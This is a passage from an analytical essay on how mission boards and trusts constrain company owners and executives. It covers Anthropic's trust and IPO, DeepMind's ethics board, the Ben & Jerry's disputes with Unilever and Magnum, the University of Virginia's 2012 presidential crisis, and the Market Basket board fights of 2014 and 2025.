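Public shareholders have little formal influence because they cannot elect or remove the trust's four directors, and the founders can outvote them on the other three. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relayed CNBC's reporting, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The company also warned that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests in the "short, medium or long-term".

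The listing also cut the stake shareholders need to sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose, from about $22 billion at the offer price to $2 million. The directors would probably win a case over a careful safety decision, but a suit could still force them to explain what they knew.

Most unhappy shareholders would sell, which would lower the value of employees' shares and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Index funds would not, because they hold a company's shares for as long as it belongs to the index. Intropic, a research firm, expected such funds to buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. They could soften a fall in the share price, but not by enough for the trustees to ignore it.

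### The trust's part in the decisions of 2026

The clearest test of the trust so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

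Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, gave management's reasons. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes him as telling TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Management's argument was that a company that paused alone would leave the most advanced AI to developers with weaker protections. GovAI, a research organisation, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections. But it warned that many companies had modelled their own policies on Anthropic's.

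The trust had a limited formal role in such changes. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the board approved changes in consultation with the trustees. The trustees could therefore give their opinion and, if the board ignored it, elect different directors later. In his explanation, Kaplan did not say whether the trustees supported the February change, argued against it in private or asked for amendments.

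The trustees' opinion would have been valuable because the pledge to pause concerned exactly the situation for which Anthropic created the trust, a conflict between safety and commercial pressure. Thoughtful trustees could have accepted Kaplan's argument, especially if they believed that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve nothing. They could also have answered that a company which drops a commitment when it becomes expensive shows that the commitment meant little. In a short public statement, the trustees could have told outsiders which argument they found more convincing.

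It is also unclear whether the trustees caused that summer's pauses. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The post is good evidence that the work stopped, but not of the trustees' role, because management had its own reasons to be careful a few months before a public offering.

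Anthropic's prospectus lists other examples of restraint. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cyber abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators to keep its computing power for research and safety. Both decisions cost it some revenue. They are evidence about management's priorities, but they would be better evidence about the trust if management had initially wanted to do the opposite.

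*The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, reports that the trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. If so, the trustees can check management's claims without becoming AI researchers. They could make this power more useful by requesting reviews routinely, so that a request doesn't look like an accusation.

### Could OpenAI's crisis happen at Anthropic?

Anthropic has claimed that the events at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. A sudden dismissal of the chief executive by a few directors looks less likely there, because the trustees have to work through directors, the founders are united, and the directors would have to expect opposition from people with half of the general votes. Investors could also read about the trust before buying shares, whereas many people learned how OpenAI's board worked only when it dismissed Altman.

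Anthropic's board could still dismiss the chief executive and then lose control of the company. Four directors could remove him at a single meeting. Researchers could then threaten to leave, and several rivals could afford to hire them. The founders' share would not calm the staff, and it could give them a leader with more formal power than Altman had when he was campaigning to return.

Some of the same features support the opposite criticism, that the trust is powerless. The trustees work at a distance from the company, took years to fill their seats and have never publicly overruled anyone. The founders may be able to change the trust's powers with the employees' help. According to thezvi, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises but does not intend to slow down alone and wants any broader slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Trustees who disagreed would have to challenge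 a strategy that the founders and most of the staff seem to support.

This criticism is plausible but too sweeping. The trust chooses most of the directors, and no outside investor can stop it. The directors know that the trustees can replace them, which may affect how they vote even if the trustees never mention it. The trust is also better protected from Amazon and Google than it was under the 2023 design. But there is no evidence that it could prevail in a disagreement with the founders.

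The trustees would probably be most effective on decisions that need little cooperation from others. They could ask their directors to insist on an outside review before a model's release, or to delay it for a month, and Anthropic has the money to wait. The founders would have less reason to fight a month's delay than Amodei's removal as chief executive, and employees would have less reason to leave. Removing him would be harder because it would require solid evidence, four loyal directors, a respected successor, and founders who either agreed or could not persuade the staff to resist.

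The balance of power would shift if the founders left. If their group had fewer than three founders or successors for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition would begin, after which Anthropic would cancel the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The trust would then face public shareholders without a founder majority between them. Anthropic's directors would also serve staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware law, stockholders usually need cause to remove directors with such terms. The trustees could therefore find it harder to replace a director just as they became the most powerful body in the company, unless Anthropic's charter makes an exception for the trust.

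## Mission oversight inside a parent company: DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

Anthropic's trustees can elect directors because their trust owns shares that carry that right. A mission board inside a subsidiary, which another company owns outright, usually has no such shares. It has to rely on promises made when the company was sold, or on the parent company's fear of losing valuable people.

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, relied mainly on its people to protect its mission, while Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000, relied on a contract. Both parent companies eventually got their way on the decisions they cared about most.

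### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought the company for about $600 million. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis did not have to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. He wanted Google's money and computing power, and spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give him both and let him keep control.

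One of those terms was an ethics board. Hodson reported in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, under the control of an Ethics Board. It also barred Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

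On paper this was a major concession, since Google would not have controlled the most valuable thing its subsidiary might ever make. But the agreement covered a technology that did not exist, and experts disagree about what would count as AGI. Neither company has published the text, so outsiders do not know who would decide whether a system qualified. Until a system was judged to qualify, the board could not use its main power, and Google could settle DeepMind's budget and its place in the company without the board.

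The board's membership was also secret. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on it, which would have made it better at restraining Google than at restraining DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the company, told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that he distorts DeepMind's mission. If Hassabis and his co-founders did sit on the ethics board, it would have been badly placed to judge whether that was true.

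### The loss of DeepMind Health

Google's first serious intrusion was into a part of DeepMind that the AGI agreement did not cover. In 2016 Suleyman set up a health division, which developed a program called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because Streams used patients' records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology.

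One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members owed no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company openly.

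In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, although Suleyman had written in 2016 that patients' data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said that none of their contracts had moved to Google or would move without the hospital's consent.

The panel's members could complain publicly about the takeover, but the hospitals had more power because each could refuse to transfer its contract.

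### The attempt to leave Google

By then Hassabis had been trying for years to loosen Google's hold on the whole of DeepMind. When Google reorganised under a new parent, Alphabet, in 2015, he wanted DeepMind to become a separate unit. Alphabet's executives refused, according to people who knew of the effort, because they considered AI too important to the business and because DeepMind's only customer was Google. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders said they planned to break away.

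DeepMind's leaders wanted a separate legal structure with independent directors. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one of their ideas was to adopt a legal form that nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, according to the Journal passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

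According to Mallaby's book, Hassabis and Suleyman also persuaded Reid Hoffman, later one of the directors who left OpenAI's board in 2023, to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

### What each side could threaten

The founders' strongest threat was to leave and take their researchers with them. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, DeepMind's only shareholder. Google preferred employing those researchers at arm's length to losing them to Facebook or Apple.

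The founders' threat to leave gave Google a reason to grant DeepMind independence only if Google's expected loss from refusing was greater than its loss from agreeing. Suppose that independence would have destroyed half of DeepMind's value to Google, and that the founders' departure would have destroyed 60 per cent because so many researchers would have followed. If Google saw a 30 per cent chance of their leaving, its expected loss was 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6) from refusing and 50 per cent from agreeing. The founders would have had to convince Google that they were more than 83 per cent likely to leave (0.5 ÷ 0.6).

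The founders had several reasons to stay. Hassabis's shares from the sale were probably worth about £100 million, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with that money. Moving the team to another technology giant would not have resolved their objection to control by a single company. No known term of the sale let them take DeepMind's technology if they left.

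Hoffman's pledge made leaving more realistic, but it was small compared with DeepMind's costs. The company lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. At that rate, $1 billion would have lasted about 18 months, even if Google had given up its shares for nothing. DeepMind would also have had to keep Google as a customer and supplier of computing power, or find replacements for both roles.

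Google would still own DeepMind if the talks failed, so it could let the talks continue for as long as the researchers kept working. It did not need to threaten to cut off money or chips. The founders depended more on Google each year as their research needed more computing power.

### How the talks ended

In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. According to TechYes, which cited the Journal, Google's reason was that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. That is a fair argument for an owner to make, because Google had bought the company and covered years of losses, and the founders wanted it to keep funding research it would no longer control.

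A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had explored different structures over the years and was proud to have "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". DeepMind did have autonomy in much of its daily research. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much outside health care.

Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it. The Journal's reporter identified this board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. The founders had asked for outside oversight of Google, but this board was internal. The Journal did not report what had happened to the original Ethics Board.

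After ChatGPT's success, Google was less willing to keep a separate laboratory. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind in the AI race (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis ran the combined group, so in one sense he gained more influence over Google's AI than independence would have given him. But he held that influence as an executive whom Google could reassign, not as a director with rights of his own.

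In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job at DeepMind and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations from California and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Google described Hassabis's new role as an expanded one, focused on science and long-term strategy, and Hassabis said he wanted time to think about the big picture. Even if the change was entirely his choice, DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive to argue for its independence.

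A dispute over military work raised the same problem. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentator's post, describes the resignation of Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The post argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. There is no public sign that anyone tried to enforce such a condition in court. One researcher's resignation does not put enough pressure on Google to change a government contract.

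### What Ben & Jerry's got in writing

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield sold their company to the consumer goods group Unilever for a reported $326 million. The merger agreement left Ben & Jerry's with its own board, whose role was "providing leadership for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity" (quoted in Magic Baltimore, *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*). Independent directors held most of the seats and chose their own successors.

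Unilever kept primary responsibility for finance and operations. It also appointed the brand's chief executive, although it had to consult the board first. The independent directors could therefore decide what Ben & Jerry's stood for, but the chief executive who carried out their decisions and everyone who controlled the budget owed their jobs to Unilever.

The arrangement worked for about two decades, during which the brand campaigned on many progressive causes. Most of those campaigns probably cost Unilever little and may have helped sell ice cream. But the agreement gave one side "primary" responsibility for the social mission and the other "primary" responsibility for operations, and many decisions involve both. This overlap mattered only when a campaign became expensive.

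### The dispute over sales in the West Bank

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, because sales there were inconsistent with its values. It planned to let its Israeli licensee's contract expire at the end of 2022. According to the announcement, the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but Anuradha Mittal, chair of the independent board, said the board had not approved that promise.

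The decision angered the Israeli government, and several American states sold or restricted their investments in Unilever. It also upset some US investors, including Nelson Peltz, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

In June 2022, Unilever bypassed the board by selling the Israeli business to the licensee, Avi Zinger, who could then keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever argued that the merger agreement gave the board a say over the social mission but left financial and operational decisions to the parent, and that the sale was such a decision. It also said it had listened to different views over the previous year and believed the sale was the best outcome for the brand in Israel.

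The independent directors saw the same sale as an attack on the mission and the brand, because someone else would now sell Ben & Jerry's in a place where the directors had decided it should not be sold. Both readings are reasonable. A contract that divides authority by subject works badly when a decision falls under two subjects and neither side has final authority to decide which one applies.

The board sued within a week and asked a federal judge in New York to block the transfer until he could hear the whole case. He refused in August 2022 because he found no harm that money could not later repair, which a claimant normally has to show to win such an order. The two sides settled that December. The board had managed to make its decision on the territories public, but it could not make Unilever keep to it.

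### Gaza, a dismissal and a new owner

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked the brand from publicly supporting a ceasefire in Gaza and other Palestinian causes. Unilever denied the claims.

In March 2025 the board also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove David Stever, the brand's chief executive, because he supported the social mission, and that it had not consulted the directors as the merger agreement required. Unilever replied that it had repeatedly tried to follow the correct process with the board. Stever had started as a tour guide and worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than 30 years. He was about as sympathetic a chief executive as the board could hope for, but its right to be consulted could only delay his dismissal.

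Greenfield resigned in protest that September, after 47 years. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that in December Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9 per cent stake. The board's contractual rights survived the change of owner, and Magnum relies on the same merger agreement to defend its conduct.

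Magnum soon used its authority more aggressively than Unilever had. It introduced a code of conduct and term limits that counted years already served, and six of the eight directors, including Mittal, left the board. Magic Baltimore reported that the two who remained were the chief executive and a director whom Unilever had appointed. Magnum says it did not remove anyone. It says some directors became "ineligible" because they had served too long, and others because of alleged misconduct. The former directors call the changes a coordinated dismantling of the board.

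How much the contract protects independent directors could depend on the distinction between removing a director and declaring one ineligible. If the parent can write eligibility rules and apply them retroactively, a promise not to remove independent directors protects them very little. But if it can never set such rules, directors who choose their own successors could stay for life, and nobody could act against one who behaved badly.

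Magnum also stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that gives the brand's money to other nonprofits. In March 2026 the foundation won permission to join the lawsuit. Liz Bankowski, its president, said the case was about whether a company could "withhold funding when prior commitments and values become inconvenient". Magnum told Marrow that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement and standard corporate governance".

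### The court ruling and Magnum's counterclaims

On 21 August 2026 the judge dismissed major parts of the case (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026), including the claims about censorship and the silencing of Mittal. Several claims about control of the company and money the parties owe each other survived (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). The court has therefore not yet settled whether Magnum could push the directors out.

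Magnum went ahead without waiting for an answer, and five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation. Cohen said Magnum had appointed the directors improperly, while Alex Gerrity, a spokesperson for Ben & Jerry's, said the appointments gave the brand the governance that the merger agreement called for. If the former directors win, they may have to ask the judge to undo months of decisions by the new board.

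On 4 September Magnum filed its own claims against Mittal. It called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", and accused her of appointing friends to the board ahead of independent candidates. It also said she had channelled about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she founded.

Mittal's lawyer responded that Magnum was trying to intimidate her because of her support for Palestinian rights, which had displeased Peltz. The lawyer also said that Unilever executives had earlier dismissed the same allegations as slander. Peltz's investment firm, which owns about 3.7 per cent of Magnum, declined to comment, Claims Journal reported. Mittal has sued for defamation.

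No court has tested these accusations. The claim about the Oakland Institute should be the easiest to check, because the foundation's records would show who approved the grants and whether Mittal disclosed her interest and stayed out of the decision. If she did neither, Magnum would have a good reason to want her removed, whatever it thought of her politics. An independent board needs conflict-of-interest rules as much as any other board, and neglecting them gives a hostile parent company an excuse to impose its own.

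### How far a contract can protect a mission

The Ben & Jerry's agreement gave the company's board more rights than most founders get when they sell. Its main weakness was that the board could enforce these rights only in court, and courts are slow and mostly award money.

Suppose a large drug company buys Marram, an invented company that makes AI models for medicine, and promises that an independent board will decide which models are safe to release. The parent later releases a model the board rejected, which will earn it an extra $50 million. If the board has a 60 per cent chance of winning in court, and the judge would award $10 million, the parent expects to pay $6 million and gain $44 million overall by breaking its promise. The award would have to exceed about $83 million (50 ÷ 0.6) to deter it.

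Harm to a mission is hard to express in dollars, so a judge is more likely to award too little than too much. The founders could write a large payment for a breach into the contract, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A court order to stop the release would work better, if the board could get it in time. Ben & Jerry's directors went to court within days of the sale in Israel but could not get an order in time.

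A contract can reduce the need for judges by changing who has to act first. The merger agreement could have required the board's signature for any sale of the brand's rights in a particular country, so that Unilever had to persuade the directors or go to court itself. It could also have let the board veto the dismissal of a chief executive, or put several years of the foundation's money in a separate account at the start. Founders could also keep an option to buy the company back if the parent broke specified promises, though owners with a majority of a company's votes need none of these protections.

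Each of these terms would have lowered the price Unilever was willing to pay, and perhaps ended the deal. But founders are in the best position to ask for such terms before the sale, when the buyer still needs their signature. Afterwards the buyer needs only their cooperation, and may learn to manage without it.

### What DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's could stop

DeepMind reportedly had a contract with strong language about AGI, but no known rights over its own structure, leadership or place within Google. It was protected mainly because Google wanted to keep Hassabis and his researchers, and so had reason to preserve the things they would have quit over. For years they stayed in London and pursued long-term research that lost hundreds of millions of pounds.

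That protection failed whenever Google judged that most of the researchers would put up with a decision. Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, rejected its plan for independence and merged it with Google Brain, and no mass departure followed. OpenAI's staff posed a far greater threat in 2023, when Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs and they were demanding Sam Altman's return rather than a new legal structure.

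Ben & Jerry's had the opposite problem. Its directors could take public positions that embarrassed the parent and could sue it, and they won a settlement in 2022, but they could not stop Unilever from selling the Israeli business, replacing the chief executive or spinning off the brand. Nor could they stop Magnum from cutting off the foundation's money and reshaping the board. Unilever and Magnum did not depend on a few irreplaceable employees to make ice cream, so even Greenfield's resignation did not interrupt production.

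The brand depends on its customers, many of whom associate it with its founders. Cohen has asked Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who share the brand's values, and has threatened a boycott of all Magnum's products, including Breyers, Klondike and Talenti, if it refuses. A boycott could begin at once, without a court ruling. But to force a sale, it would have to last long enough to cost Magnum more than it earns by keeping the brand, and a long boycott would also damage the business Cohen wants investors to buy.

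## Staff revolts against other boards: the University of Virginia and Market Basket

A boycott like the one Ben Cohen has threatened against Magnum has helped force a sale before. In the summer of 2014, employees and customers of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, brought the business close to collapse, and the owners who had dismissed its chief executive sold their shares. In 2012, professors at the University of Virginia helped get their president reinstated 16 days after her removal. Neither group owned shares or had a single rival offering jobs to everyone, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave in 2023, so the two cases show what staff can do without those advantages. In 2025 Market Basket's board removed the same chief executive again, and this time he did not return.

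### How the University of Virginia lost its president

The University of Virginia is a public university with a mission board, the Board of Visitors. At the time of the revolt, the board had 16 voting members, whom the state's governor appointed and the legislature confirmed. Most came from business, and no professor had a seat. The fullest account of the revolt is *College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). The AAUP speaks for professors, so it was not neutral, but it interviewed most of the people involved. The board declined to meet its investigators.

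Teresa Sullivan had been president for nearly two years when Helen Dragas, a property developer who chaired the board as its rector, set out to replace her. Over several weeks, Dragas spoke to each member separately. Only one reportedly disagreed outright. Others went along, some because they assumed Dragas knew the university better than they did. No member asked for a board meeting or spoke to Sullivan, and the board ignored a procedure for evaluating the president that it had adopted seven months earlier.

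On 8 June 2012 Dragas and the vice rector, Mark Kington, told Sullivan that they had the votes to remove her and that the faculty did not support her. They wanted an answer within 24 hours. Sullivan agreed to resign because she thought a public fight would harm the university. Two days later three members of the board's executive committee accepted her resignation. The rules at the time required only two, so Dragas and Kington could legally have acted alone for the whole board.

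The announcement quoted Sullivan as saying she had "a philosophical difference of opinion" with the board. She later told the investigators that she had no idea what this meant, and that she and Dragas had used the phrase because the press release needed a reason. Dragas told deans and vice-presidents that the university faced an "existential threat" from tight budgets, falling real pay for professors and the spread of online teaching, and that it needed a bolder leader with a strategic plan.

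Those were serious problems, but they did not explain why Sullivan had to leave immediately. She had also taken the job with explicit instructions not to write a new strategic plan for the university's teaching and research, because professors were tired of plans that nobody carried out.

### Faculty, donors and the governor

The faculty senate said on 11 June that the decision had "blindsided" it. More than 30 department chairs and programme directors backed the senate the next day. Dragas refused to say more, saying employee evaluations were confidential, and the board began to lose the people it needed to run the university.

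John Simon, the provost (chief academic officer), signed a statement supporting the board on 14 June, at Dragas's prompting. Three days later he told an emergency meeting of about 500 professors that the board's next actions would show him whether he still wanted to help lead the university. The senate then passed a motion of no confidence in the board by a large majority. On 18 June about 2,000 people rallied outside the building where the board was meeting.

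In the early hours of 19 June the board named Carl Zeithaml, the dean of the undergraduate business school, as interim president. Kington resigned later that day. On 21 June Dragas published a list of ten challenges facing the university and conceded, "we did the right thing, the wrong way". But the deans called for Sullivan to stay, and on 22 June Zeithaml suspended talks about taking the job.

Professors could also look for work elsewhere. The Washington Times (2012) mentioned other universities that hoped to poach them, and American School & University's *University of Virginia president is reinstated* (2012) relayed a report of "talk of mass faculty defections". There is little sign that many had left by then. Professors usually need months to change universities, particularly if they have a laboratory and students, so this threat was slower than the one OpenAI's directors faced.

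Donors added financial pressure. The university received less than 6 per cent of its budget from the state, so it depended on other money, including gifts. Some donors withdrew their support or threatened to, according to the AAUP, and the alumni association received more than 6,000 emails, few of which backed the board. On 23 June the council of the university's fundraising foundations also called for Sullivan's reinstatement.

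Dragas had told the governor, Robert McDonnell, of the plan two days before she asked Sullivan to resign, and he had publicly expressed confidence in the board. On 22 June he told the members to settle the matter at their meeting on 26 June or he would ask them all to resign. He did not tell them what to decide, but he demanded a "unified statement". The board could hardly have produced one by confirming Sullivan's removal, because the interim president had stepped back and the deans wanted Sullivan. The board voted unanimously to reinstate her.

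Without the deadline, the board might have waited for the protests to fade over the summer. The faculty made it very hard to replace Sullivan, but the available evidence doesn't show whether they would have won without the governor and the donors.

### What investigators made of the board's process

The professors' association (AAUP) found the decision "procedurally and substantively arbitrary", as quoted by Inside Higher Ed. In its *Report of the Committee on College and University Governance, 2012–13* (2013), it blamed the board's failure "to understand the institution over which they presided". The board stood by its earlier response to the investigators and said it and Sullivan were now working together openly.

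The university's accreditor, the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools, had more power to make the board change. Universities need accreditation to receive various forms of federal student aid, and it affects professors' access to most research funding (The Cavalier Daily, 2013). In December 2012 the accreditor put the university on warning for a year. The accreditor's president, Belle Wheelan, said the university appeared to have broken a rule against control by a minority of the board, according to a news report republished by the American Council of Trustees and Alumni. The accreditor also faulted the university's policy on the faculty's role in governance.

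ACTA thought the accreditor had overstepped its role and asked the US Department of Education to investigate, as Associated Press' *Group files US DOE complaint on U.Va. ‘warning’* (2012) reported. ACTA had itself helped train the board's new members.

The board changed its rules before the accreditor lifted the warning in December 2013. Removing a president now takes a two-thirds vote at a meeting of the full board, and the executive committee needs at least three members to act. Professors also gained non-voting seats on the board's committees. A badly informed board could still make the same mistake, but its members would have to discuss the decision first, and one of them might ask whether anyone had spoken to the president.

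McDonnell reappointed Dragas to the board and the legislature confirmed her in January 2013, although she stepped down as rector that June, according to Higher Ed Dive.

### The Market Basket revolt of 2014

The Demoulas family owns Market Basket, which has no mission board. The company now has about 90 stores, more than 30,000 employees and annual revenue of almost $8 billion. Its low prices and employee profit-sharing plan have earned it unusual loyalty from shoppers and staff. Much of what is known about its two disputes comes from Laster (2026), the judge's decision in the second, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*.

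Arthur T. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008. He ran the stores well but saw little need for a board. "There's only one boss in the company," he told the directors in 2012. In June 2014 a relative who had usually supported him sided with his cousins, which gave them a majority of the shares. They replaced two directors, and the new board dismissed him for failing to provide information or meet its members. He later admitted he had not given them the information they asked for.

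Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers then refused to deliver fresh food. Customers stayed away, some in sympathy and some because the shelves were empty, according to Boston 25 News' *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling*. Many suppliers stopped filling orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue over six weeks and came close to bankruptcy. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire got involved in the negotiations.

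In August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5 per cent stake to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, which the buyers financed with debt. Demoulas returned as chief executive. The revolt had made the company so costly to hold that its majority owners were willing to sell, but his return also depended on a buyer who could raise the money and wanted him back.

The staff also probably did not act on their own. Demoulas has denied any part in the walkout, but his top lieutenant testified that Demoulas had asked more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Laster concluded that Demoulas had led the revolt while keeping his ability to deny it.

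### What the board did differently in 2025

After the sale, each sister owned about 20 per cent of the company, Demoulas owned 28 per cent, and a trust for their children held the rest. The sisters felt that he shut them out, and between 2019 and 2023 they used their votes to put three outside directors on the five-member board.

In August 2024 the new directors gave Demoulas a written list of five points. They asked for forward-looking budgets, a say in building projects costing more than $10 million, and presentations from other executives. They also wanted the company not to celebrate the 2014 walkout, and did not want his children to succeed him. A publicity campaign for the walkout's tenth anniversary began five days later. Demoulas made no concrete progress on the list, and in January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would dismiss him.

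The directors sounded out a possible interim chief executive and asked a recently retired executive whether staff would walk out again. He doubted they would. In April two people told the directors that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. The directors also learned that Demoulas had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for their support in 2014, and had not told the board.

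The three directors hired lawyers and public relations firms, and formed a committee without Bill Shea, a director they thought would warn Demoulas. On 28 May they suspended Demoulas with pay, along with two lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law. They told the press they had "credible allegations" of a planned walkout.

OpenAI's directors could also have suspended their chief executive during an investigation in 2023. Market Basket's investigators interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees, and reported in September that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout and boycott if he lost his job. The investigators came from Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that was advising the directors and later represented them in court, so their report is weaker evidence than an independent one would be. At the trial Demoulas denied knowing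 of any talk of a walkout, but the judge did not believe him.

Demoulas fought back that summer with a public relations campaign. Its website published the directors' and sisters' contact details, and some of them received death threats. A newspaper column called for a boycott, which the campaign promoted. Two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally support, and the company got a court order against them.

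Mediation failed, and on 9 September the board dismissed Demoulas. Don Mulligan, the finance chief, took over as interim chief executive. Several of Demoulas's allies also lost their jobs.

### The Delaware ruling

On the evening they dismissed Demoulas, before he could sue, the directors filed Market Basket's *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)* (2025) to have a court confirm that the dismissal was valid. By the trial in December, Demoulas no longer disputed that the board had followed the legal formalities. He argued instead that the directors had acted in bad faith to help his sisters win a family quarrel.

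On 20 April 2026 Laster ruled for the directors. He applied Delaware's business judgment rule, under which a court accepts a rational decision by informed, disinterested directors who act in good faith. He held that directors may rely on hearsay and may decide for themselves how much to investigate before they act. He also accepted that the directors had a rational reason to exclude Shea. *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that strong financial results do not protect a chief executive from dismissal.

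The judge did not decide whether the dismissal was wise. He accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and wrote that "only time will tell" whether the directors' decisions would turn out well. Boston 25 News reported that, about a year after his suspension, Demoulas announced he would not appeal, though his spokesperson said he would continue his efforts to "set right what has gone so wrong here".

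### Why the two outcomes differed

| Factor | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners behind the board | Cousins with 50.5 per cent | Sisters with about 61 per cent |
| Preparation | New majority dismissed him soon after taking control | Outside directors had a majority for 19 months before suspending him |
| First step | Dismissal | Paid suspension of Demoulas and five allies |
| Staff | Walked out for six weeks | No comparable walkout |
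| Customers and suppliers | Widespread boycott; many suppliers refused orders | Calls for a boycott, with little visible effect |
| His way back | Buying the cousins' shares with his sisters | Persuading or buying out his sisters |

Ownership probably made the largest difference. In 2014 Demoulas's sisters helped him buy out the people who had dismissed him. NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026) reported that by 2025 the sisters had elected the directors who dismissed him, and that the board said the company was not for sale. One director valued the business at $4.8 billion or more in 2024. At that valuation, a 61 per cent stake would cost about $2.9 billion before accounting for the company's debts, nearly twice the price of the cousins' shares in 2014.

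The board's preparation may also have helped, but it is hard to say how much. Suspending the likely organisers could have prevented a walkout, though the retired executive's doubts suggest that a walkout might have failed anyway. Either way, the board never faced a revolt like the one in 2014, so its success does not show that a well-prepared board can survive one.

There is too little evidence to establish why tens of thousands of customers behaved differently than they did in 2014. In a handful of interviews, Boston 25 News' *Longtime Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas' ousting was valid, judge rules* found shoppers who felt sorry for Demoulas but kept buying groceries there. One said she shopped at Market Basket because it was the cheapest.

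Both disputes involved the same company and chief executive, but the owners, the directors, their grounds and their methods were all different, and 11 years had passed. The first dispute also influenced the second, because the directors planned around the danger of another walkout and chose when to act. Comparing the two therefore cannot show which difference decided the outcome.

### What carries over to companies like OpenAI

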